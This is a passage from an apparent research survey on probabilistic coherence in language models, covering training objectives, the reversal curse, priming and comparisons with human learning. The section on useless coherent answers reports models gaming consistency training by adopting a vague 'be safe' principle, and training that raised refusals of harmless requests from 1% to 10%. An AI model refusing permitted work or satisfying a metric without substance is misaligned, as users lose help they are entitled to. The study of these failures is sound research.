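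One reason to train a model on a Bayesian program's predictions, even when the correct answers are available, is that a correct answer contains much less information about the right probability. In the coin example from the section on updating, a Bayesian with a uniform prior who has seen two heads in three flips gives the next flip a 60% chance of heads. A model trained on this forecast is given the 60% directly, while a model trained on outcomes is given only "heads" or "tails" and would need about 100 similar cases before the share of heads was typically within 5 points of 60%. Over enough cases, both kinds of training teach the same probability.

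Training a model to imitate a program's predictions requires a program that has the prior and the probability of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis. Such programs exist for designed tasks but not for most questions people ask, so the method's value depends on how far the improvement transfers to those questions. The model may also copy the program's mistakes. If the program starts with a badly wrong prior, its predictions will be coherent but inaccurate, and so will those of a model that imitates it perfectly.

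Outcomes are a noisier training signal, but using them requires no such program. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on the outcomes of forecasting questions. Andrews reports that this reduced arbitrage violations on Paleka and colleagues' benchmark, even though the training did not target consistency.

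Training with a proper scoring rule could make a model more coherent without ever comparing two of its answers. Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening and a model gives 60% to both the event and its negation. When the model is asked about the negation separately, an answer of 40% has the best expected score, so the reward pushes the model's answer down and the contradiction disappears. Because the true probabilities are coherent, a model that gets closer to them on every question must eventually become more coherent too.

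But a fall in arbitrage violations doesn't prove that this happened. The benchmark's measure gives extra weight to errors near 0% and 100%, so a model that merely stopped giving extreme probabilities could also score better. Measuring accuracy on the same questions would help to show whether the model had become a better forecaster or was only avoiding extremes.

### Penalising incoherence directly

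Andrews proposes using the arbitrage profit itself as a penalty in training. This is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee against a set of answers. A program would divide the possible outcomes into cases, such as combinations of weather in Boston and New York, and write questions about groups of these cases. The model would answer them in a fixed role, such as a weather forecaster. The cases determine how the events are related, so the program could calculate the profit without waiting for the weather.

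The bettor's stakes show how the model's answers need to change. If $b_i$ is the best stake on event $i$, raising the model's probability for that event by a small amount changes the profit by $-b_i$ times that amount. In the earlier stock example, the bettor bought a third of a unit on each of two narrow ranges of returns, so raising the probability of either by 0.3 percentage points would reduce the profit by 0.1 points. Eleven of the 14 answers had no stake, so small changes to them would not affect the profit. Training the model to reduce this profit would therefore correct only its worst contradiction until that one shrank enough for another to affect the profit.

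The program writes the questions, so it can produce as many as training requires. Andrews suggests having a second model look for questions that the first is likely to answer incoherently, and describing the same events in several ways so that giving them different probabilities also counts as a contradiction. He also proposes similar penalties for incoherent choices, such as in how a model divides a budget between investments that pay off in different circumstances. Coherent statements don't guarantee coherent choices, and Andrews cites *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which found that the probabilities models state don't fully explain their decisions.

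Andrews proposes this but reports no training run. Andrews and Sarkar also suggest rewarding a model for its answers to a whole set of questions, though they did not train one either. They argue that an exact calculation may give a less variable reward than a learned model of quality. They have some reason for optimism, since GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent when one prompt contained all 14 questions about a stock. Training might teach a model to consider the related questions even when a user asks only one.

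LawZero has a more ambitious objective for its Scientist AI, which Potash describes as a predictor that doesn't pursue goals of its own. Its Predictor gives probabilities for statements in ordinary language, including possible explanations of the evidence, and its Explainer proposes those explanations. The system can answer a question directly or average the Predictor's answers over many proposed explanations, as in the law of total probability.

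LawZero's training objective penalises inconsistent probabilities among the explanations. Its only minimum is the Bayesian posterior, the distribution given by applying Bayes' rule to the evidence. But Andrews's penalty is zero for every coherent set of answers, including absurd ones. A Predictor that reached LawZero's minimum would give the same answer by both routes.

None of the seven models in Potash's experiment had this training, so the experiment doesn't test whether training reaches that minimum. The results do suggest that averaging over cases is no substitute for the training. When the two routes disagreed strongly, the answers built from parts were less accurate for Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

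### Coherent answers that are useless or false

The main objection to training for coherence is that a model can become coherent without learning anything. It could give the same probabilities whatever the evidence, or become completely certain of a set of claims that are consistent but false. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained on their measure might learn to satisfy it without forecasting any better. Training on many different rules makes this harder but not impossible, because any probability distribution, however inaccurate, satisfies them all.

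Pres and colleagues ran into a version of this problem in a second experiment, which involved no probabilities. Llama 3.1 8B described in words how it handled different kinds of risky request, and a jury of language models judged whether its responses fitted the description. After simple consistency training, models often said they followed the principle "be safe", which fits almost any response. A model that refused everything and said so would also have been consistent.

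To prevent this, Pres and colleagues asked for specific descriptions and used jurors with opposing ethical theories, who would tend to disagree about a vague rule. They also penalised needless refusals when training the responses. These measures largely worked when training changed the descriptions. Another model used the descriptions to write requests that Llama should refuse, and Llama refused 92% of them, up from 36%. Training that changed the responses instead made Llama much harder to trick into harmful answers, but it also raised Llama's refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%.

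Andrews accepts that coherence is not enough and wants the penalty to supplement other training signals, including accuracy. The combination has a useful mathematical property. Let $S$ be a proper scoring rule for questions with known outcomes, $\ell_\infty$ the arbitrage profit and $\lambda$ the weight on it. If $p$ stands for the true probabilities and $q$ for any other answers, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,[S(p,y)]+\lambda\,\ell_\infty(p)\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\,[S(q,y)]+\lambda\,\ell_\infty(q)$$

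The true probabilities have the best expected score and allow no arbitrage profit, so they are still optimal when training also penalizes that profit.

The coherence penalty can also help a model learn more from known outcomes. Suppose a model gives an event and its negation 60% each. The penalty alone would be equally low if the model changed these to 60% and 40%, 50% and 50%, or 40% and 60%. If the event happens 60% of the time and the model is also scored on it, only the first pair both minimizes the penalty and gets the best expected score. The model then learns the right probability for the negation without being scored on any question about it. The penalty doesn't help in this way with a question about 2050 that has no logical connection to any scored question.

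In practice, no model knows all the true probabilities, so the weight on the penalty matters. For an event that happens 90% of the time, one model might give 90% to the event and 20% to its negation, which is slightly incoherent but informative. Its expected Brier score, averaged over the two questions, is 0.095, and its arbitrage profit is 0.05. Another model might answer 50% to both, with a Brier score of 0.25 and no arbitrage profit. If training minimises the Brier score plus $\lambda$ times the profit, the uninformative model has the lower loss whenever $\lambda$ is above 3.1.

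## How learning in models differs from learning in people

The training methods in the previous section change a model's weights. A fact learned this way often stays tied to the wording used in training. The model may give the fact's obvious consequences no extra probability, yet raise the probability of the same words where they don't belong. Models have less of this problem when the fact is in the prompt. People also learn in more than one way, but they learn from far less language than models do, and from many things other than language.

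### What each learns from

Children learn to speak from fewer than 100 million words, while developers typically train large language models on trillions, more than 10,000 times as many. The BabyLM Challenge, which began in 2023, invites researchers to train the best model they can on a realistic number of words for a child. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) reports that one track allows fewer than 100 million words and another fewer than 10 million.

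*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entries in the first challenge outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried to make training more childlike by ordering the text from easy to hard, mostly without success. The tests focus on grammar and sentence understanding. A model can learn grammar from a collection of 100 million words because grammar recurs in every sentence, but such a collection leaves out most of the facts that a large model has learned. The results are therefore stronger evidence about learning a language than about learning enough about the world to forecast events.

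Children see, touch and act, and then find out what happens. A base model's only feedback is which token came next. Post-training adds ratings and automatic checks, but these mostly apply to written answers.

Learning from text can distort a model's probabilities, because people don't write about everything equally often. Suppose it rains on 30% of days in a town, and a resident mentions the weather online on 60% of wet days but only 10% of dry ones. In 100 days there will be about 18 posts about rain and 7 about dry weather, so 72% of the posts concern rain. A model that reproduced the frequencies in these posts would greatly overestimate the chance of rain, while someone who looked out of the window every morning would estimate about 30%. A model can also learn from weather records, but many events have no such records.

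### The same fact in the weights and in the prompt

A model can learn a fact through fine-tuning or in context, from its prompt. If the two kinds of learning were equivalent, the model would draw the same conclusions from the fact either way.

*The Reversal Curse* (2023) showed that a language model trained on a fact stated in one order can fail to recall it in the other. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a 350-million-parameter version of GPT-3 on sentences that described a fictional person and then gave the person's name. Given a description, the model produced the right name 99.9% of the time. Given a name, it never produced the right description. When the statement was in the prompt, four sizes of GPT-3 reversed it 97% to 100% of the time, so the models could reverse a fact but didn't do so when it was stored only in their weights.

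The reversal curse is a failure of coherence as well as of memory. If Daphne Barrington is the only director of a certain film, the claim that she directed it and the claim that its director is Daphne Barrington must have the same probability. But a model with the reversal curse can give her name a probability near 1 after one wording and near 0 after the other.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two kinds of learning more systematically by either fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, on a set of documents or putting the documents in its prompt. In a test on the fictional celebrities from the earlier study, the model had to match a description to one of four names. It was nearly perfect with the documents in the prompt and scored close to zero after fine-tuning.

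The fine-tuned model's accuracy was close to zero, which is worse than the 25% expected from guessing. Whichever description the question gave, the model always preferred names that had come after a description in training, because fine-tuning had taught it which names tend to end a sentence.

The gap was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger structure. Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories based on real animals and objects but replaced the words with invented ones, so dogs became "gruds" and mammals "abmes". Here fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals. Related facts may have helped. For example, learning that eagles have wings could help a model connect eagles with birds, even if it never read that eagles are a type of bird. Learning from the prompt still worked better on average, but neither method did well when the only fact given about a category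 was the larger category it belonged to.

The researchers also had a model write out what followed from the training documents, then added these conclusions to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then often worked as well as learning from the prompt, or better. But someone has to decide before training which kinds of conclusion the model should write out.

### Why one direction doesn't teach the other

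The training objective helps to explain the reversal curse. For the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle", treating each word as one token, the log loss is

$$-\ln P(\text{Plato})-\ln P(\text{taught}\mid\text{Plato})-\ln P(\text{Aristotle}\mid\text{Plato taught})$$

None of these terms contains the probability of "Plato" after "Aristotle's teacher was", so training on the sentence can change that probability only as a side effect.

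Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested training that hides words and makes a model fill them in from the words on both sides. On reversed questions about the fictional celebrities, BERT-Large, an older model designed for filling in gaps, reached 86% accuracy, and a version of Gemma 3 4B reached 45%. When the researchers never hid the name that the reversed question would ask for, accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could try this. Both models also appeared to store a fact and its reversal separately, rather than as one fact that could be read in either direction. Such training therefore seems to teach the reversal as a second fact, though the analysis looked only for simple, linear relationships between the two and could have missed a more complicated link.

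Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that more text doesn't solve the problem. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the pattern in which a few items are extremely common and most are rare. If the most common fact appears a million times and frequency falls in proportion to rank, the fact ranked 100,000th appears ten times. If writers put that fact in one order 80% of the time, there is an 11% chance that the other order never appears. A fact that appears only once appears in only one order. They propose training on every text a second time with its word order reversed but its names intact.

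A model can fail to recall a fact simply because the prompt is worded differently from the training text, even when both present the fact in the same direction. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained two copies of Pythia-410M, a small open model, on invented countries and capitals. One copy first saw 1,000 capitals only as statements, while the other saw the same capitals in five forms, including questions and instructions. Both were then trained identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements. The table shows how often each copy correctly completed a prompt about the new capitals.

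| Prompt | First trained on statements only | First trained on five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |

Both copies had learned the new capitals about equally well, so they differed in how well they could retrieve them. The 0.0% result did not change with four times as much training on the new facts. Earlier practice with other forms helped even when it was about currencies or paired every country with the wrong capital. Both copies still had difficulty with the two wordings that were least like the practice forms.

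Jang and colleagues also restored a missing answer without further training. They replaced the model's internal state just before the answer to "- Capital of X:" with its state after the ordinary statement, and accuracy rose from 0% to 96%. A low token probability after one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't learned a fact. However, these were small models trained on artificial facts, and large models are trained on far more varied wordings.

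### How far human memory shows the same split

People can also find recall harder in one direction than the other, as when reciting the alphabet backwards. But someone who remembers reading that Plato taught Aristotle can work out from that sentence who Aristotle's teacher was. Recalling the sentence serves the same purpose as putting it in a model's prompt.

*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) connects this ability to a well-known theory of memory in which the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly learns general patterns from many of them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that retrieving a single experience also lets an animal use it for a purpose the animal didn't have at the time. Their main example comes from rat experiments in the first half of the twentieth century. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored food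 and water in a maze, but went quickly to the right place when they were later hungry or thirsty.

The researchers trained artificial agents on a similar task, reaching 15 objects in each of several mazes. The agents often passed five other objects but never had to find them during training. Agents that relied only on their weights did poorly when tested on these five. Agents that could also retrieve records of relevant earlier episodes did significantly better, though still much worse than on the 15 trained objects.

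A model trained from scratch on relations among 1,000 invented entities failed almost completely on 200 reversed facts it had never seen, but it got most of them right when the original statement was retrieved into its context. The model had to learn to use retrieved facts, however. When the researchers removed the training documents that showed a statement together with its reversal, accuracy with retrieval was only about 12%.

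In these experiments the researchers made sure that the retrieved records always included a relevant one, whereas people have to find the right memory themselves and often fail. The link to the hippocampus is also incomplete, because damage to that region and its surroundings impairs some kinds of latent learning in animals but not others. It is useful to compare fine-tuning to slow learning in the cortex, and the prompt to recalled experience, but the analogy doesn't show that the mechanisms are the same.

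### Reading forwards, backwards and in shuffled order

The order in which a model reads its training text can matter too, although probability theory says that it shouldn't affect the total probability of a text. For two words $a$ and $b$,

$$P(a)\,P(b\mid a)=P(b)\,P(a\mid b)$$

Suppose that of 100 two-word texts, 30 are "black coffee", 20 are "black tea", 10 are "green coffee" and 40 are "green tea". "Black" is the first word in 50% of the texts, and "coffee" follows it in 60% of those, so calculating forwards gives "black coffee" a probability of $0.5\times0.6=0.3$. "Coffee" is the last word in 40% of the texts, and "black" precedes it in 75% of those, so calculating backwards also gives $0.4\times0.75=0.3$.

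Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, prove that the same holds for a text of any length in any fixed order. Each factor in the product is the probability of the words read so far, including the new one, divided by the probability of the words before it. When we multiply the factors, everything cancels except the probability of the whole text.

Luo and colleagues tested whether models trained to read text in different orders would agree on its probability. They trained 27 GPT-2 models from scratch on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, with three random starting points for each combination of size (124, 355 or 774 million parameters) and reading order. The models read each passage of about 1,000 tokens forwards, backwards or in a fixed shuffled order. The researchers divided the text into the same tokens for every model and started every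 passage with the same marker. They point out that earlier comparisons broke one or other of these conditions and so compared the probabilities of slightly different texts.

The perplexity of a text of $n$ tokens with total probability $P$ is $P^{-1/n}$. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On 9,413 new passages, forward and backward models had very similar perplexities, with a correlation of 0.995, but the forward models had slightly lower ones, and did so more consistently at larger sizes. If the differences follow a bell curve, the forward model did better on about 58% of passages at the smallest size and 75% at the largest. Models trained on shuffled text had much higher perplexities at every size.

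The models trained on shuffled text could in principle have learned the same distribution, because the shuffle was fixed. But a GPT-2 model tends to rely on nearby tokens, and shuffling separates words that belong together. Luo and colleagues attribute the disagreements to such positional biases in how models use earlier tokens.

These disagreements show that at least two of the three kinds of model failed to learn the true distribution. They are between different models, so they don't show that any one model is incoherent. A model that always reads forwards gives each text exactly one total probability. *ConTestS* (2024) tested single models and found contradictions within them. The probability a model gave a group of words depended on the order in which it completed them, and among models that read in one direction, larger ones had greater discrepancies.

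### Common text and surprising facts

Models also do better when the right answer is a common piece of text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 decode messages in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely one. In a 2024 follow-up, they found that the reasoning model o1 was considerably better at many such tasks, but it still did worse on unlikely text than on likely text and wrote more reasoning before answering.

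Relying on frequency can be sensible. Suppose a smudged word looks four times as much like a rare word as like a common one, but the common word appears 20 times as often. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is the rare word is only $4/(4+20)$, or about 17%. A cipher is different because it has one correct solution. Decoding every letter correctly leaves no uncertainty, so if frequency affects a model's answers, that is a sign that the model hasn't fully carried out the procedure.

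Frequency also affects what happens when a model learns something new. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) added 1,320 short texts to a model's training, one at a time. One text ended by linking joy with the colour vermilion. Afterwards the model also used "vermilion" for sand, human skin and polluted water. Sun and colleagues call this "priming", after the effect in psychology in which one experience influences the response to a related one.

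The measure is the word's probability after training divided by its probability before, averaged over prompts on the same theme. A word can have a large ratio and still be unlikely. If training raises "vermilion" from 0.001% to 0.1%, the ratio is 100, but the word would appear only once in a thousand answers.

The best predictor of priming was how surprising the word was in the new text. Priming usually followed if the model had given the word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and there was little priming above that level. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models, and three exposures to a text were enough to produce it.

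A possible reason is that the model has to raise a surprising word's probability further. Going from 0.001% to 90% is a change of about 13.7 in log-odds, while going from 10% to 90% is a change of 4.4. In PaLM 2, memorisation and priming rose together early in training. They didn't in Llama or Gemma, so the size of the change can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues say they don't yet know the mechanism.

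Rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising word more gradually cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in the other two models. Discarding the largest 8% of the weight changes cut it by a median of 96% in PaLM 2, and the model still learned the text. When the text was in the prompt instead of the training data, the link between surprise and priming was much weaker.

The reversal curse and priming together show that the effects of training a model on a new fact don't follow the fact's logical implications. The model can fail to learn the reversed statement and still change what it writes about an unrelated subject such as sand. A coherent forecaster would update its probability for the reversed statement and leave its probabilities about sand unchanged.

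### Whether similar errors mean similar learning

Zhu and Griffiths found in 2024 that models' probabilities for combined events deviate from the rules of probability in the same pattern as human judgments, and suggested that the Bayesian Sampler might explain both. A shared mechanism is a natural explanation when two systems make the same unusual mistakes, and the case for one is stronger if both also respond in the same way when an experimenter changes how they learn.

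*Curriculum Effects and Compositionality Emerge with In-Context Learning in Neural Networks* (Russin, Pavlick and Frank, 2024) provides evidence of this kind. People learn two categories better from examples grouped by category when one simple rule separates them, but better from mixed examples when the boundary depends on two features at once. Psychologists have often explained this difference by proposing that people have two separate learning systems.

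Russin and colleagues reproduced both effects in a single neural network. The network could learn the simple rule from examples in its context, and grouping the examples helped. It learned the harder boundary less well from context, so it made more errors, which led to larger changes in its weights. Grouping then hurt learning because training on the second category overwrote what the network had learned about the first.

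However, the network preferred grouped examples because the researchers had previously trained it on tasks with grouped examples. Its behaviour shows that one network can produce both human patterns, but not that people acquire them in the same way. The researchers' test of existing language models is better evidence, because they hadn't trained those models for the purpose. The models had to predict the positions of coloured animals on a grid, and they too learned better from grouped examples.

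Different kinds of learning can also produce similar results. In Luo and colleagues' study, models trained on forward text and models trained on reversed text were about equally good at telling real neuroscience abstracts from altered ones. Both rivalled or beat human experts, who had not learned neuroscience from reversed text. However, the items that were difficult for models were mostly not the ones that were difficult for experts. Item difficulty had an average correlation of 0.74 between models, regardless of reading direction, but only 0.11 between models and experts. The study measured difficulty by perplexity for models and by the share of correct answers for people, which would lower the second correlation somewhat, but probably not enough to explain the gap.

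We can learn more about mechanisms by comparing models and people on individual items than by finding that their average scores are similar. Kamath and colleagues found that people took somewhat longer to rate the everyday inferences they disagreed on more (correlation 0.31). If models and people judged these inferences in the same way, we might expect models to reason longer about the same ones.

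Imitation is a third possibility. Models learn from text that people wrote, including their guesses, forecasts and mistakes, so a model could reproduce a human error without sharing its cause. The human-like pull towards 50% nearly disappeared in GPT-5, which shows that predicting the next token doesn't make this error inevitable, but the earlier models' errors could still have come from either imitation or a cause shared with people. To test this, researchers could train a small model on artificial text that records how often events happen and contains no human judgments. If its probabilities still deviated in the human pattern, imitation couldn't be the reason.
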